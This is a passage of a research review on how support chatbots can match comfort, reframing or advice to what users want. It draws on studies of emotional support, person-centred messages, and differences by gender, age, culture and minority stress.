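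Between 63% and 76% of Shi's participants chose the AI, depending on the study. Wenger's participants received a single message, and Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged in a live conversation. Shi's participants expected a human to be more supportive than the AI but also more judgemental, and both expectations strongly predicted which they chose.

Preferences also changed with experience. After five minutes with the AI, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

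### Which kind of empathy people care about

The choice paradox would be less puzzling if people used different definitions of empathy when rating replies and when choosing between sources. When asked "Was the response empathetic?", people attend to the wording, where chatbots do well. When they choose a deck of cards, they choose a source before they have any wording to judge. Someone can therefore rate a chatbot's reply highly and still prefer to hear from a human without misjudging either.

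Some evidence suggests that people care about inner empathy, particularly when they want someone to share their feelings or care about them. Rubin and colleagues found the label penalty for these kinds of empathy, but hardly any for understanding. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some participants in the study chose to wait for a person who would read about their experience but not reply, so better wording can't explain their choice.

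A listener's inner life can also put people off, because someone who can care about them can also think badly of them. This seems to be why many of Shi's participants preferred a machine. A person ashamed of having applied for the promotion might want a listener with no opinion of them. People who choose AI for this reason aren't necessarily confused about whether it has feelings.

Wenger and colleagues suggest that people prefer humans because they are wary of algorithms in general, and that empathy has little to do with it. People are also reluctant to take advice from AI about moral dilemmas or dating. The label results count somewhat against this explanation, since general wariness should have lowered ratings of understanding as much as ratings of care, but the choice studies alone can't rule it out.

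In nearly all of this research, the human replying was a stranger, often a paid one. Cameron points out in the Penn State interview that people may accept less skilful empathy from a best friend because of who the friend is. If people value inner empathy as part of a relationship, comparisons with strangers leave out most of what they value. Developers can use blind ratings to support a claim that a chatbot's wording is more empathic than that of a particular group of writers. To claim that users feel better understood, they need replies honestly labelled as AI or human and ratings from the users themselves, including those who would rather have talked to a friend but couldn't reach one.

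## Telling whether a person wants comfort, advice or neither

A well-written reply can still annoy someone if it gives the wrong kind of help. Some SENSE-7 users, for example, objected to immediate solutions. The right kind of help depends on the person's support preference, meaning what they want for a given problem at a given moment. Two colleagues who miss out on the same promotion may want different kinds of help, and either may want something else ten minutes later.

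Many psychologists who study this compare comfort with reframing, which means suggesting another way to see a situation. Reframing needn't recommend any action, so it isn't quite advice, and results about it may not hold for advice.

### Matching help to the problem

Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed in 1990 that the most useful kind of support depends on the problem. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults and Social Support* (2025) summarises their optimal matching model, which divides support into two groups. Action-facilitating support is roughly practical support, and also covers goods and services. Nurturant support is roughly emotional support, and also covers a sense of belonging.

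The model describes a stressful event by how undesirable it is, how controllable it is, how long its consequences last and which part of life it affects. Controllability matters most in choosing between the two groups. Someone preparing for a promotion interview can use coaching, but once the panel has chosen other people, coaching can't change the decision and comfort should help more. Real problems are often only partly controllable. After missing this year's promotion, the person can still influence next year's decision and choose whether to stay.

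According to the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, support in theory improves coping only to the extent that its type matches the demands of the problem. But Batenburg and Das (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, cite several studies that found the predicted effects and several that did not. They suspect the results differ partly because researchers classified the events themselves, although two people who lose the same job may disagree about how bad the loss is and whether they can do anything about it.

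Batenburg and Das tried matching the reply to the way a person talks about a problem. They had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about the most stressful event in their lives at the time. Half explored their deepest emotions, and half wrote about the event's consequences, its opportunities and how they had coped. Each then received a comforting reply, a reframing reply or no reply. The researchers expected comfort to work best after emotional writing and reframing after more analytical writing.

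Matching the reply to the type of writing did not help. After emotional writing, people who got the reframing reply reported less negative emotion (1.64 on a five-point scale) than those who got comfort (2.35) or no reply (2.19), and comfort was no better than no reply. After analytical writing, the reply made no significant difference. Participants rated the two replies as equally supportive, pleasant and appropriate, and their ratings were unrelated to how they felt.

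This doesn't refute Cutrona and Russell, since Batenburg and Das matched replies to writing style rather than controllability. They also tested only one stock message of each kind. The comforting message said the sender recognised a lot in the writer's story, although nobody had read it. The reframing message called the writer's way of dealing with the situation admirable, so praise may explain part of the effect. The groups were also small, and the key result for emotions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for how serious each event was.

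### Relief without recovery

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports that people share 80% to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone. Studies of real events have found no consistent link between talking about an upsetting experience and getting over it, though most people believe that talking gets rid of the feeling. People who have talked also usually say that it helped.

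Bernard Rimé, a Belgian psychologist, explains this by separating relief from recovery. Distress makes people want comfort and company, and a sympathetic listener brings relief by providing both. But the memory can stay upsetting because of the goal that the event blocked, the belief it contradicted, and the person's first interpretation of it. The person who missed the promotion still wants the job, had believed that training others would count for something, and takes the result as proof of stupidity. Sympathy doesn't change any of these, so the distress returns, along with the urge to talk about it again.

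Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 pairs, mostly close friends, partners or siblings. One member of each pair watched a disturbing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then discussed it with the other for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told each listener to be either empathic or emotionally neutral, and either to offer a more positive perspective or to give no opinion. Two days later, most of the viewers returned and saw the film again.

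| Viewer's rating | With an empathic listener, compared with a neutral one | With a reframing listener, compared with one who gave no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Upset just after talking (1 to 10) | Higher (7.01 against 6.23) | Lower (6.17 against 7.10) |
| Upset two days later (1 to 10) | No significant difference | Lower (5.70 against 7.08) |
| Closeness just after talking (1 to 7) | Higher (6.46 against 5.95) | No significant difference |
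| Closeness two days later | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Viewers with empathic listeners also tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial, although the difference was not statistically significant. They felt closer to their listener and less lonely, but the film upset them just as much the second time.

This evidence does not show that chatbots should reframe instead of validating. The reframing instructions told listeners to insist that the viewer's emotions were normal and legitimate, so even the "neutral" reframers were meant to validate. They also had good news to share, such as stricter laws and the closure of the livestock markets in the film. A chatbot discussing a missed promotion seldom has such facts to offer. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation* (2026), a small study with short conversations, found that reframing had only a limited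 effect on mood.

Still, comfort alone can become a habit. Friends who repeatedly go over the same problems and feelings, which psychologists call co-rumination, tend to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that followed women for six months after a distressing event. How much they talked about the event predicted how much they talked about it three months later, and this link strengthened over time (from .34 to .61). How far they had recovered predicted almost nothing, which suggests that talking increased their need to talk.

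### Person-centred messages

Some comforting messages are much better than others, a difference that Rimé's distinction leaves out. The communication researcher Brant Burleson ranked them by person-centredness, which is how far a message acknowledges, explores and legitimises the other person's feelings. He asked people what they would say in situations such as their best friend being the only classmate not invited to a party. *Emotional Support* (Zdybel, 2015) reproduces the scale, which has three levels of three steps each. The examples here are invented replies to the person who missed the promotion.

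| Level | What the message does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low: denies the feelings | Condemns them | "It's petty to resent your colleagues." |
| | Says they aren't justified | "It's only a job title." |
| | Ignores them | "You got promoted last time, so be glad of that." |
| Moderate: accepts them implicitly | Distracts from them | "Let's talk about your holiday." |
| | Acknowledges them and stops there | "I'm sorry you didn't get it." |
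| | Explains the event but not the feelings | "Maybe they had to fill the other team first." |
| High: recognises them explicitly | Names them without exploring them | "I know you feel bad, but people here rate you." |
| | Explains why the person has them | "You taught them the job, so of course it's humiliating to see them move past you." |
| | Sets them in a wider context | "Being passed over can feel like a verdict on you, though panels often choose for reasons that have little to do with ability." |

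The highest step on Burleson's scale is partly reframing, so the best comfort includes some of what Rimé thinks recovery requires. This may explain why comfort sometimes helps more than Rimé's theory predicts. In *How does the comforting process work*, 258 people discussed an upsetting event with someone trained to show low, moderate or high person-centredness. Person-centred comfort, delivered with warm body language, improved their feelings directly and also encouraged them to put their thoughts into words.

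A chatbot doesn't need to explore feelings in every message. *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* coded 223 conversations turn by turn. Even when the listener had been trained to be highly person-centred, only 24% of the turns were coded as high. But the coding scale measures how well someone comforts, and can't show whether the other person wanted comforting.

### Advice nobody asked for

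Advice can imply that someone hasn't thought of the obvious, and it puts pressure on them to act. Researchers who study politeness call the wish for approval positive face, and the wish to be free from imposition negative face. Floyd and Ray's *Thanks, but no thanks* uses this distinction to help explain unwanted support, which 503 people described from their own lives. An offer of support can threaten both kinds of face, and refusing it risks offending the person who made it. A chatbot has no feelings to hurt, so users may find it easier to refuse its advice, but they still have to read it and explain what they wanted instead.

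Some unsolicited advice is welcome. People seem to rate it lower mainly when they weren't open to advice, and many who would like advice never ask for it. Lend an Ear penalizes unsolicited advice, so it would mark down some replies that the recipient was glad to get.

The quality of the advice also matters. In *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues had 244 people discuss a real problem with a friend. The results supported a theory that how people receive advice depends on its content and politeness, the adviser, the recipient and the situation. The researchers add that studies need to follow how people's opinions of advice change over time. For example, someone may find a draft email pushy in the evening but useful the next morning.

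### Signals of a support preference

An explicit request, such as "I don't need advice, I just need to complain", is the most reliable signal. Questions are usually clear too. *When support is needed*, a study of an online forum about alcohol problems, treats them as signs that someone wants information. "What do you think?" is harder to interpret because it can be a request for an opinion or for reassurance.

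People often miss even direct requests. In one experiment in *I hear you (not)* (2018), 224 people read two stories as if a friend were telling them. Some versions included three requests for the reader's own experience, feelings and thoughts. Readers were no more likely to think the friend wanted another perspective when the story included these requests. With or without them, readers assumed the friend mainly wanted comfort.

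*Venting or advice-seeking phrasing* is a weaker signal than a request. In another experiment from the same paper, 187 people described a worrying event to a camera, as if on a video call with a friend. The researchers told some to seek comfort, some to seek a different perspective, and the rest just to share. Those seeking comfort used more emotion words ("I feel sad"), while those seeking a perspective made more judgements about the event ("I really didn't see this coming"). But the instructions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in emotion words and 5% in judgements, compared with 12% in direct requests for the friend's view. All three groups also wanted comfort about equally.

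Listeners seem to do better in live conversation. In *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2025) recorded eight-minute conversations in which one person described an upsetting situation and another responded naturally. Both then watched the video in 20-second fragments. For each fragment, speakers rated what support they had wanted, and listeners rated what they had given. The more speakers wanted a kind of support, the more of it listeners reported giving. But these listeners could hear the speaker's voice, which a text-only chatbot can't do.

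The strength of a person's emotion doesn't show which kind of help to give. Pauw and colleagues found that people wanted both more comfort and more reframing as their emotions intensified, although the researchers had expected them to want less reframing. A chatbot that responds to strong distress with sympathy alone may make the same mistake as the readers in *I hear you (not)*, who took distress as a sign that someone wanted comfort.

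The emotion a situation provokes may be a better guide to what help a person wants than the topic, which mostly shows what help is possible. In *Sense or sensibility* (2017), people imagined telling a friend about a situation and rated replies that comforted them or reframed the situation. They liked comfort about equally whatever the emotion, but disliked reframing on its own when angry or sad. They were more open to it when they felt worry or regret, perhaps because worried people are still unsure what will happen and people with regrets want to do better next time.

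These results come from imagined events, and some of the reframing was very poor. The reframing offered after a friend's suicide, for example, began "At least you know that this is what she wanted." When 280 people recalled real conversations, the researchers found no sign that the value of comfort or reframing depended on the emotion. There is also no firm evidence that comfort has to come first. That order worked better in the first experiment with imagined events, mainly for an ordinary bad day, but not in the second.

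*The stage of the problem* is a plausible signal, but researchers have hardly tested it. Batenburg and Das describe a proposal from 1986 that people need emotional support in a crisis, help rethinking things during a transition, and material help when demands are constant. Rimé likewise argues that people aren't ready for a new perspective soon after an event, which is when they talk about it most. In the experiment by Batenburg and Das, people who had just poured out their feelings benefited from reframing. This is consistent with both claims, because for most of them the event was about a year old or older, so they were upset without being in a crisis.

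*Reactions to the previous turn* are probably the second-best evidence, after an explicit request, because they concern help the person has already received. Someone who answers a suggestion with "It's not that simple" and tells the story again may feel that the chatbot hasn't understood. Someone who asks how to word an email the chatbot suggested has accepted the plan. Silence and a polite "thanks" are much less informative. None of these studies measured how accurately such reactions reveal a preference, so this ranking rests mostly on common sense.

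### People who don't want a display of empathy

Some people want neither comfort nor advice. Rimé and colleagues list informing or warning others among the reasons people give for sharing an emotion. Some people just want to get their thoughts in order. Any sympathy from a chatbot can also put people off.

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, found both reactions to the same system. They had 100 employees of a large US technology company discuss a stressful work situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked eleven questions, from what had happened to how they might see it as a challenge, and acknowledged their answers without giving advice. Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so simply writing about the problem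 might have reduced stress as much.

One participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another felt the chatbot was trying too hard. A third called a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and a fourth said it "still felt like it was trying to be understanding". The researchers hadn't asked about attitudes to AI, so these volunteered comments can't show how common either reaction is.

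The complaints also had different causes, which call for different changes. Someone who dislikes simulated feeling might accept a chatbot that drops "I'm so sorry" and shows that it has followed the story. That would fit the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, in which the AI label hardly hurt replies that expressed understanding. Another participant got "lots of validation" and would have preferred a challenge. One thought their simple problem didn't need so many turns, while another disliked that the session led to no action. No change of wording would satisfy the participant who objected that the chatbot "was not a real person".

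### Warm wording from a system that can't help

Empathic wording may do harm when the system can't deliver the help its tone suggests. *Who Cares* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) cites a study of a vaccination chatbot whose empathic phrasing was meant to support users' autonomy. When the chatbot more often failed to answer their questions, this phrasing made users feel less autonomous. Branch and Covaci's explanation is that warmth raises expectations, so a failure to answer is more disappointing.

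To illustrate the problem, they had GPT-5.2 write warm and neutral replies for three situations, though they didn't test the replies on users. In one situation, someone asks a public service's chatbot why it rejected their application. In the warm reply, the chatbot says it is sorry the person is dealing with this, which makes it sound like an ally even though it represents the institution that made the decision. An employer's chatbot would have the same problem if it consoled someone about a promotion the employer had refused.

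One vaccination study and three untested examples are weak evidence for a general rule, but a user in the stress study described a similar mismatch. The chatbot seemed to reply as if everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, although the other team had already shown otherwise. Kind wording can't make up for a mistake like that, and may make it look as if the chatbot ignored what the user said.

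### One complaint about a boss

Suppose someone types, "My boss presented my analysis as his own work today, in front of the whole department. It's the third time." One more sentence from them could show whether they want comfort, advice or neither, and the chatbot's first reply should be different in each case.

| Preference | Extra sentence | First reply |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "I just need to tell someone." | "That's the third time he's taken credit for your work, and now the whole department has seen it. Anyone would be angry. What was it like to sit through?" |
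| Advice | "How do I stop him doing it again?" | "You could send the next analysis to the whole team yourself before the meeting, so everyone knows whose it is. You could also ask him privately to let you present it. How does he usually take criticism?" |
| Neither | "Add it to my log. No sympathy, please." | "Third incident: he presented your analysis to the whole department as his own work. Which analysis was it, and who else was there?" |

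Without the extra sentence, the signals conflict. Cutrona and Russell's model favours advice, because the person may be able to stop it happening a fourth time. The person's likely anger favours comfort, and makes a reframing such as "He may not have realised" particularly risky. "It's the third time" could mean that the person is ready to act or that they are angrier than ever.

If a chatbot has only the complaint to go on, it could acknowledge what happened in one sentence, then ask whether the person wants to work out how to stop it or talk about today first. Someone who just wanted the event logged would have to read one unnecessary sentence and correct the chatbot, but that is less annoying than three paragraphs of sympathy.

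## Why age, gender and culture change the support people expect

When a message doesn't show what help its writer wants, a developer may be tempted to guess from the writer's age, gender or culture. According to popular books, women want to talk and men want solutions, and people hold similar beliefs about teenagers, older people and East Asians. Psychologists have tested many of these beliefs by studying how people support friends, relatives and spouses, and have found some real differences between groups and proposed reasons for them. The reasons matter to a chatbot developer because some, such as the fear of burdening a friend, may not apply when the listener is a machine.

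### Men, women and the "different cultures" claim

In the 1990s, writers such as Deborah Tannen and Julia Wood argued that men and women grow up in separate cultures of communication. On this view, girls learn that talk creates closeness, while boys learn that it gets things done and protects their independence. If so, a woman who missed a promotion would want a friend to talk with her about how she feels, while a man would want a plan or a change of subject.

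Brant Burleson, who devised the person-centred scale for comforting messages, thought that men and women largely want the same kind of emotional support. His review, *The experience and effects of emotional support* (2003), draws much of its evidence from his own group's work. In one study, men and women rated 27 comforting messages for sensitivity and effectiveness, and the messages' level of person-centredness explained about 80% of the variation in ratings. Women rated the most person-centred messages slightly higher than men did, and the least person-centred slightly lower, but both clearly preferred messages that explored the person's feelings.

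The 80% figure partly reflects the messages chosen, which ranged from condemning someone's feelings to exploring them. Hardly anyone likes being called petty, so including such messages leaves little of the variation for sex to explain. Chatbots rarely condemn users' feelings, and sex might explain a larger share of the variation between two competent replies.

The preference also holds in conversation. In an experiment in *Effects of helper and recipient sex* (2003), men and women told a trained helper about a recent upsetting event. Both sexes felt most comforted by helpers who combined highly person-centred talk with warm body language, whether the helper was a man or a woman.

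*Purdue study shows men, women share same planet* (Purdue News, 2004) describes three studies led by Erina MacGeorge, with 417 women and 321 men. When supporting friends, men gave advice slightly more often, and women were slightly more likely to affirm the friend or offer help, a difference of 2%. Men and women were equally receptive to friendly, useful advice, and their preferences among comforting comments differed by 3%. Purdue News doesn't define these percentages, but if they are shares of the variation in scores, 3% corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation.

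Men and women seem to differ more in the comfort they give than in the comfort they like. Burleson reports that women typically use more person-centred messages, and MacGeorge that men tend to be somewhat more dismissive of other people's feelings. MacGeorge attributes this to upbringing, since adults encourage girls more than boys to think about others' feelings. But men dislike dismissive replies too, so many would dislike a chatbot that consoled them the way men console each other.

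Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, since Burleson co-wrote MacGeorge's three studies, and many of their participants were American students. But Leaper, in *Gender Similarities and Differences in Language*, also concludes that average differences in how men and women talk are usually negligible or small. The size and direction of these differences depend on the situation, including how well the speakers know each other. Wood later acknowledged that the similarities often outweigh the differences.

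### How much two groups overlap

A real difference between groups can be a poor guide to what one person wants. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, rate what they want after a bad day on a scale from 0 (only advice) to 100 (only comfort). Group A averages 53 and group B averages 47, and the scores in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large between samples of this size, so a paper could truthfully report that group A wants more comfort than group B.

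A chatbot that gave comfort to everyone in group A and advice to everyone in group B would match a person's leaning 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Group A's average is 3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, above the midpoint of the scale, so 56% of the group leans towards comfort. Group B leans towards advice by the same amount. The two averages are only 6 points apart, while about two-thirds of group A score between 33 and 73, a range of 40 points.

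Larger gaps help less than one might expect:

| Averages of A and B | Cohen's d | Area the two curves share | Correct guesses from group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 and 47 | 0.3 | 88% | 56% |
| 58 and 42 | 0.8 | 69% | 66% |
| 65 and 35 | 1.5 | 45% | 77% |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but a chatbot that relied on a difference of that size would still be wrong about one person in three. The sex differences in MacGeorge's studies are probably close to the one in the first row of the table.

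Small differences between groups can still matter for planning. With a million users in each group and the averages in the first row, about 120,000 more people in A than in B would lean towards comfort. That difference could justify testing a chatbot with both groups, but the chatbot can't use it to determine what the next user wants.

### Age and the time people have left

Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford, explains some age differences by how much time people think they have left. Her socioemotional selectivity theory, described with two colleagues in *Taking time seriously* (1999), divides social goals into gaining knowledge and managing emotion. People who expect a long future focus more on learning and exploring, including meeting new people. When time seems short, they care more about how they feel now and about the people closest to them.

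Age matters in this theory mainly because older people usually have less time left, so a 30-year-old with a serious illness should have some of the same priorities as a healthy 80-year-old. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* cites studies in which younger adults with chronic illnesses pursued emotional goals more, and others in which people who saw their future as limited expected more intimacy from their relationships.

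The pandemic offered a natural test, because it made young people think about death too. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, surveyed four separate samples of US adults, 1,848 people in all. They asked each person to imagine a free half-hour for an online chat with a close relative they hadn't seen recently, a new acquaintance with whom they had much in common, or the author of a book they had read. The percentages who chose the relative were:

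| Survey | People | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021, with vaccines available | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, with vaccines available | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were statistically significant only in 2021, when younger adults' odds of choosing the relative were about half those of older adults (odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.44). Jiang and Carstensen conclude that the differences reflect how much time people think they have left more than age itself. This fits earlier experiments, in which young people who imagined a shorter future chose as older people do, and the reverse was true of older people who imagined a longer one.

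The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks. Older adults chose the relative more often in all four surveys, and the gap may be real even where it wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that the change in the gap from 2020 to 2021 could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't measure how much time people thought they had left to live.

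Other findings fit the theory poorly. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges several studies in which people who saw their future as limited were no better off emotionally, and sometimes worse off. In *Emotion Regulation Failures in Daily Life in Younger and Older Adults* (Ebright-Jones, Gurera and Isaacowitz, 2025), 79 younger and 75 older adults reported for ten days on their attempts to manage their emotions. The study found no significant age difference in how often these attempts failed.

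People who choose a relative over an author are also not necessarily choosing comfort over advice. If Carstensen is right, a chatbot's bigger difficulty may be that it resembles the new acquaintance more than the relative, even when its replies are comforting.

Fredda Blanchard-Fields's review, *Everyday Problem Solving and Emotion*, concludes that older adults solve emotional and interpersonal problems more effectively than young adults, despite some cognitive decline. They fit the strategy to the problem and combine practical steps with managing the emotions involved. *Age Differences in Everyday Problem-Solving Effectiveness* (Blanchard-Fields, Mienaltowski and Seay, 2007) likewise found that older adults chose more effective strategies for interpersonal problems. For example, an older person might phone a plumber about a broken boiler straight away but let a quarrel with a sister cool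 for a week. The same person could welcome a five-step plan for an insurance claim but find one for confronting the sister crude.

Comparisons between age groups also depend on whose problems participants try to solve. Artistico, Cervone and Montes Garcia (2019), in *My Problems Are Solvable*, had younger, middle-aged and older adults describe problems from their own lives, most of them interpersonal. The participants then suggested solutions to their own problems and to those from the other age groups. Working on their own problems offset the age differences. All this research concerns how people handle their own difficulties, so it is only indirect evidence of the help they want from others.

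### What adolescents want from a helper

Adolescents often worry about what an adult will do after hearing about their problem. A systematic review, *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours*, covers 54 studies of what discourages or encourages young people's help-seeking for common mental health problems. The studies had 56,821 participants aged 8 to 26, and most surveyed them only once. In one Canadian survey of 193 students aged 11 to 15, the barriers were stigma, a wish to manage alone, a belief that nothing would help, and a fear of coercion. In rural Australia, students also worried about gossip.

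These worries conflict with a wish for help. Adolescents with anxiety or depression, interviewed for *Adolescents' perceived barriers and facilitators to seeking and accessing professional help*, struggled to balance independence against their need for support. Students in *Adolescents' experiences of a whole-school preventive intervention addressing mental health* agreed that it was important to tell an adult about serious matters, but thought that adults exaggerate and get too involved. Many wanted to try solving a problem themselves first, and one student expected a problem to become "a much bigger thing if you take it up with an adult".

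Adolescents need confidentiality to seek help at all, according to *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems*. In that study, teachers passed information about pupils to other staff, which damaged trust. The researchers advise adults not to promise confidentiality they can't guarantee. The same advice would apply to a chatbot if its developer stores conversations or can alert a parent.

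*Environmental Factors Influencing Help-seeking Behavior Among Japanese Adolescents* reports what college students recalled wanting from helpers between the ages of 10 and 15, though memories from that age may be unreliable. Much as in earlier studies, they wanted helpers who kept confidences, listened and treated them with respect. They also wanted helpers who had been through the same thing, which a chatbot can't honestly claim.

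A reply that immediately urges a teenager to tell a parent may confirm the fear that kept them quiet. Unless someone is in danger, asking what they have already tried and letting them decide what to do next is probably better.

### Explicit and implicit support across cultures

Most research on comfort and advice assumes that people will describe their problems. Shelley Taylor and colleagues use the term "explicit support" for the help people get when they do, including advice, practical aid and comfort in response to a specific problem. *Cultural Differences in Professional Help Seeking* describes "implicit support" as the comfort people get from their relationships without disclosing the problem. For example, someone who missed a promotion might feel better after having dinner with friends, without ever mentioning the promotion.

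In *Culture and Social Support*, Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008) review evidence that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask explicitly for support and benefit more from support that doesn't require disclosure. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Taylor, Sherman and colleagues found that Koreans in one study, and Asians and Asian Americans in another, reported using less social support to cope with stress than European Americans did.

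The main explanation is concern about how asking affects a relationship. According to Estrada, who reported on the research for the University of California, Santa Barbara, European Americans tend to see asking for support as an active way to solve a problem. Asian Americans worry more that asking will burden others, upset relations within the group, make the problem worse or shame their family. For them, even a generous response may therefore do more harm than good.

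*The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* describes an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues tested this with Asian American and European American participants. All were about to take a stress test, which typically involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Beforehand, some wrote a letter asking a friend for support, some wrote about a group they were close to, and the rest did an unrelated task. Among Asian Americans, those who wrote the letter felt more stressed and produced more cortisol, a stress hormone, than the others. Among European Americans, those who wrote about a group produced the most cortisol, but self-reported stress didn't differ. The letter-writers asked for help before a task they had to face alone, so the results show more about the stress of asking for support than about the benefit of receiving it.

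People can want emotional support even when they are reluctant to ask for it. In a study that Burleson reviews, married Chinese and American people both ranked emotional support first among five kinds of support they wanted from a spouse. In another, Chinese and American participants both rated highly person-centred messages as the most helpful, although the Chinese participants distinguished less between good and bad messages. When asked about their own goals in supporting someone, the Chinese participants put fixing the problem above soothing feelings, while the Americans did the opposite. The Chinese participants were living in the United States, many as students, and may have been more individualistic than people who stayed in China.

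Burleson suggests that the Chinese participants were less particular about wording because they could take a friend's concern for granted. If so, they may be less tolerant of clumsy wording from a chatbot, since it isn't a friend.

Ethnic groups within one country differ too. In another study in Burleson's review, person-centredness explained 74% of the variation in European Americans' ratings of comforting messages, 45% in Asian Americans' and 32% in African Americans'. Other things had more influence on African Americans' ratings, but this doesn't mean that they preferred dismissive messages.

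Two larger studies looked at what people give. Tanaka, Zheng and Ishii (2023), in *Cultural differences in explicit and implicit support provision and underlying motivations*, asked 208 European Americans and 225 Japanese people how they would support their closest friend through a stressful event. They then asked another 287 European Americans and 292 Japanese people how they had actually supported a friend. The average ratings, from 0 to 6 and adjusted for differences in the events and friendships, were:

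| Kind of support | Imagined: European American | Imagined: Japanese | Recalled: European American | Recalled: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 4.20 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 2.97 |
| Practical | 3.84 | 3.41 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Companionship, without discussing the problem | 3.99 | 3.22 | 3.34 | 2.96 |
| Attentiveness, or watching over the friend from a distance | 3.15 | 3.84 | 2.73 | 3.67 |

The researchers expected Japanese participants to give more companionship and attentiveness, because both are implicit support, but found this only for attentiveness. Culture accounted for 17% of the variation in emotional support when people imagined an event, but only 3% when they recalled one. People may exaggerate cultural norms when they describe what they would do. The largest gap in recalled support was for attentiveness, at about 0.8 standard deviations, as in the second row of the invented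 example.

European Americans cared more about raising the friend's self-esteem and feeling close, while Japanese participants worried more about hurting the friend by asking about the problem. Concern for the harmony of the whole group was the weakest motive in both countries. Once Tanaka and colleagues accounted for the wish to raise self-esteem and feel close, culture no longer significantly predicted how much emotional support people gave, though a survey can't prove that these motives caused the support.

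Tanaka and colleagues built on earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which had also found that European Americans gave more explicit support than Japanese people, particularly emotion-focused support. But Chen's team linked the self-esteem motive to explicit support only among Americans, while Tanaka's team found the link in both countries.

"Asian American" also covers people with different experiences. *The central role of social support* notes that immigrants differ in how long they have lived in the United States and how far they have adopted its culture. In one study it cites, Chinese immigrants who identified more strongly with Chinese values reported more social support.

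If people keep quiet because they fear burdening a friend, a chatbot should make disclosure easier, because talking to it doesn't burden anyone. Users might still fear losing face if they think someone could read the conversation. Either way, a chatbot has reason not to press for feelings, since someone who chats about a recipe after a terrible day may be getting the help they came for.

### Minority stress and advice that misses the cause

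Some stress comes from the way society treats a group. Ilan Meyer developed minority stress theory mainly to explain why sexual minorities have poorer average health. *Minority stress, distress, and suicide attempts in three cohorts* states its basic premise that prejudice exposes sexual minorities to more stress than heterosexual people in otherwise similar circumstances. *Sexual Minority Status, Anxiety–Depression, and Academic Outcomes* explains that this stress adds to ordinary stress, lasts because social structures change slowly, and originates outside the person. Minority stress includes harassment and everyday slights. *Social Change and the Health of Sexual Minority Individuals* also lists expecting rejection, hiding one's identity and applying the stigma to oneself.

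*Measurement instruments for sexual identity minority stress in adults* summarises some of the many studies that link discrimination to poorer mental health. The cause of this link is harder to establish because most research on how minority stress works measures everything at one time, as *Causal Influences of Same-Sex Attraction on Psychological Distress and Risky Sexual Behaviors* points out. Discrimination may cause distress, but distressed people may also notice or remember more discrimination.

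Suppose a man writes that he has missed a promotion, "the second time since I brought my husband to the summer party". A chatbot might suggest asking for feedback and becoming more visible to senior managers. That is reasonable advice for many people, but this man suspects he was passed over because people at work saw him with his husband. The advice implies that the problem is a shortcoming of his, and that he should fix something he may not control. Even if the reply is warmly worded, it fails as cognitive empathy because the chatbot has missed the point of his message.

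A better reply might be: "That's twice since they met your husband. I can see why you'd wonder whether that's the reason. Do you want to plan how to find out what decided it, or talk about today first?" This takes his suspicion seriously without declaring the panel prejudiced. He could be wrong, since people who have faced repeated discrimination can come to expect more of it and read ambiguous events as hostile. But the chatbot can't know, and suggesting that he imagined it would dismiss a reasonable fear.

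None of these studies tested how people respond to such replies, so this is an inference from the theory. It also doesn't mean a chatbot should bring up discrimination whenever it knows a user belongs to a minority. If the same man had written that he lost the promotion because he missed a deadline, a reply about prejudice would miss the point just as badly.

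## How chatbot users differ by age, gender, country and identity

Most of the research behind these theories concerns support from friends, relatives and strangers. Studies of chatbot users can show whether the same differences appear when the support comes from a chatbot, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some count who turns to a chatbot for support, some measure how much users trust it, and a few test which of two replies people prefer. A group can use chatbots often without trusting them much, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still want comfort one day and advice the next.

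### Who uses chatbots for support

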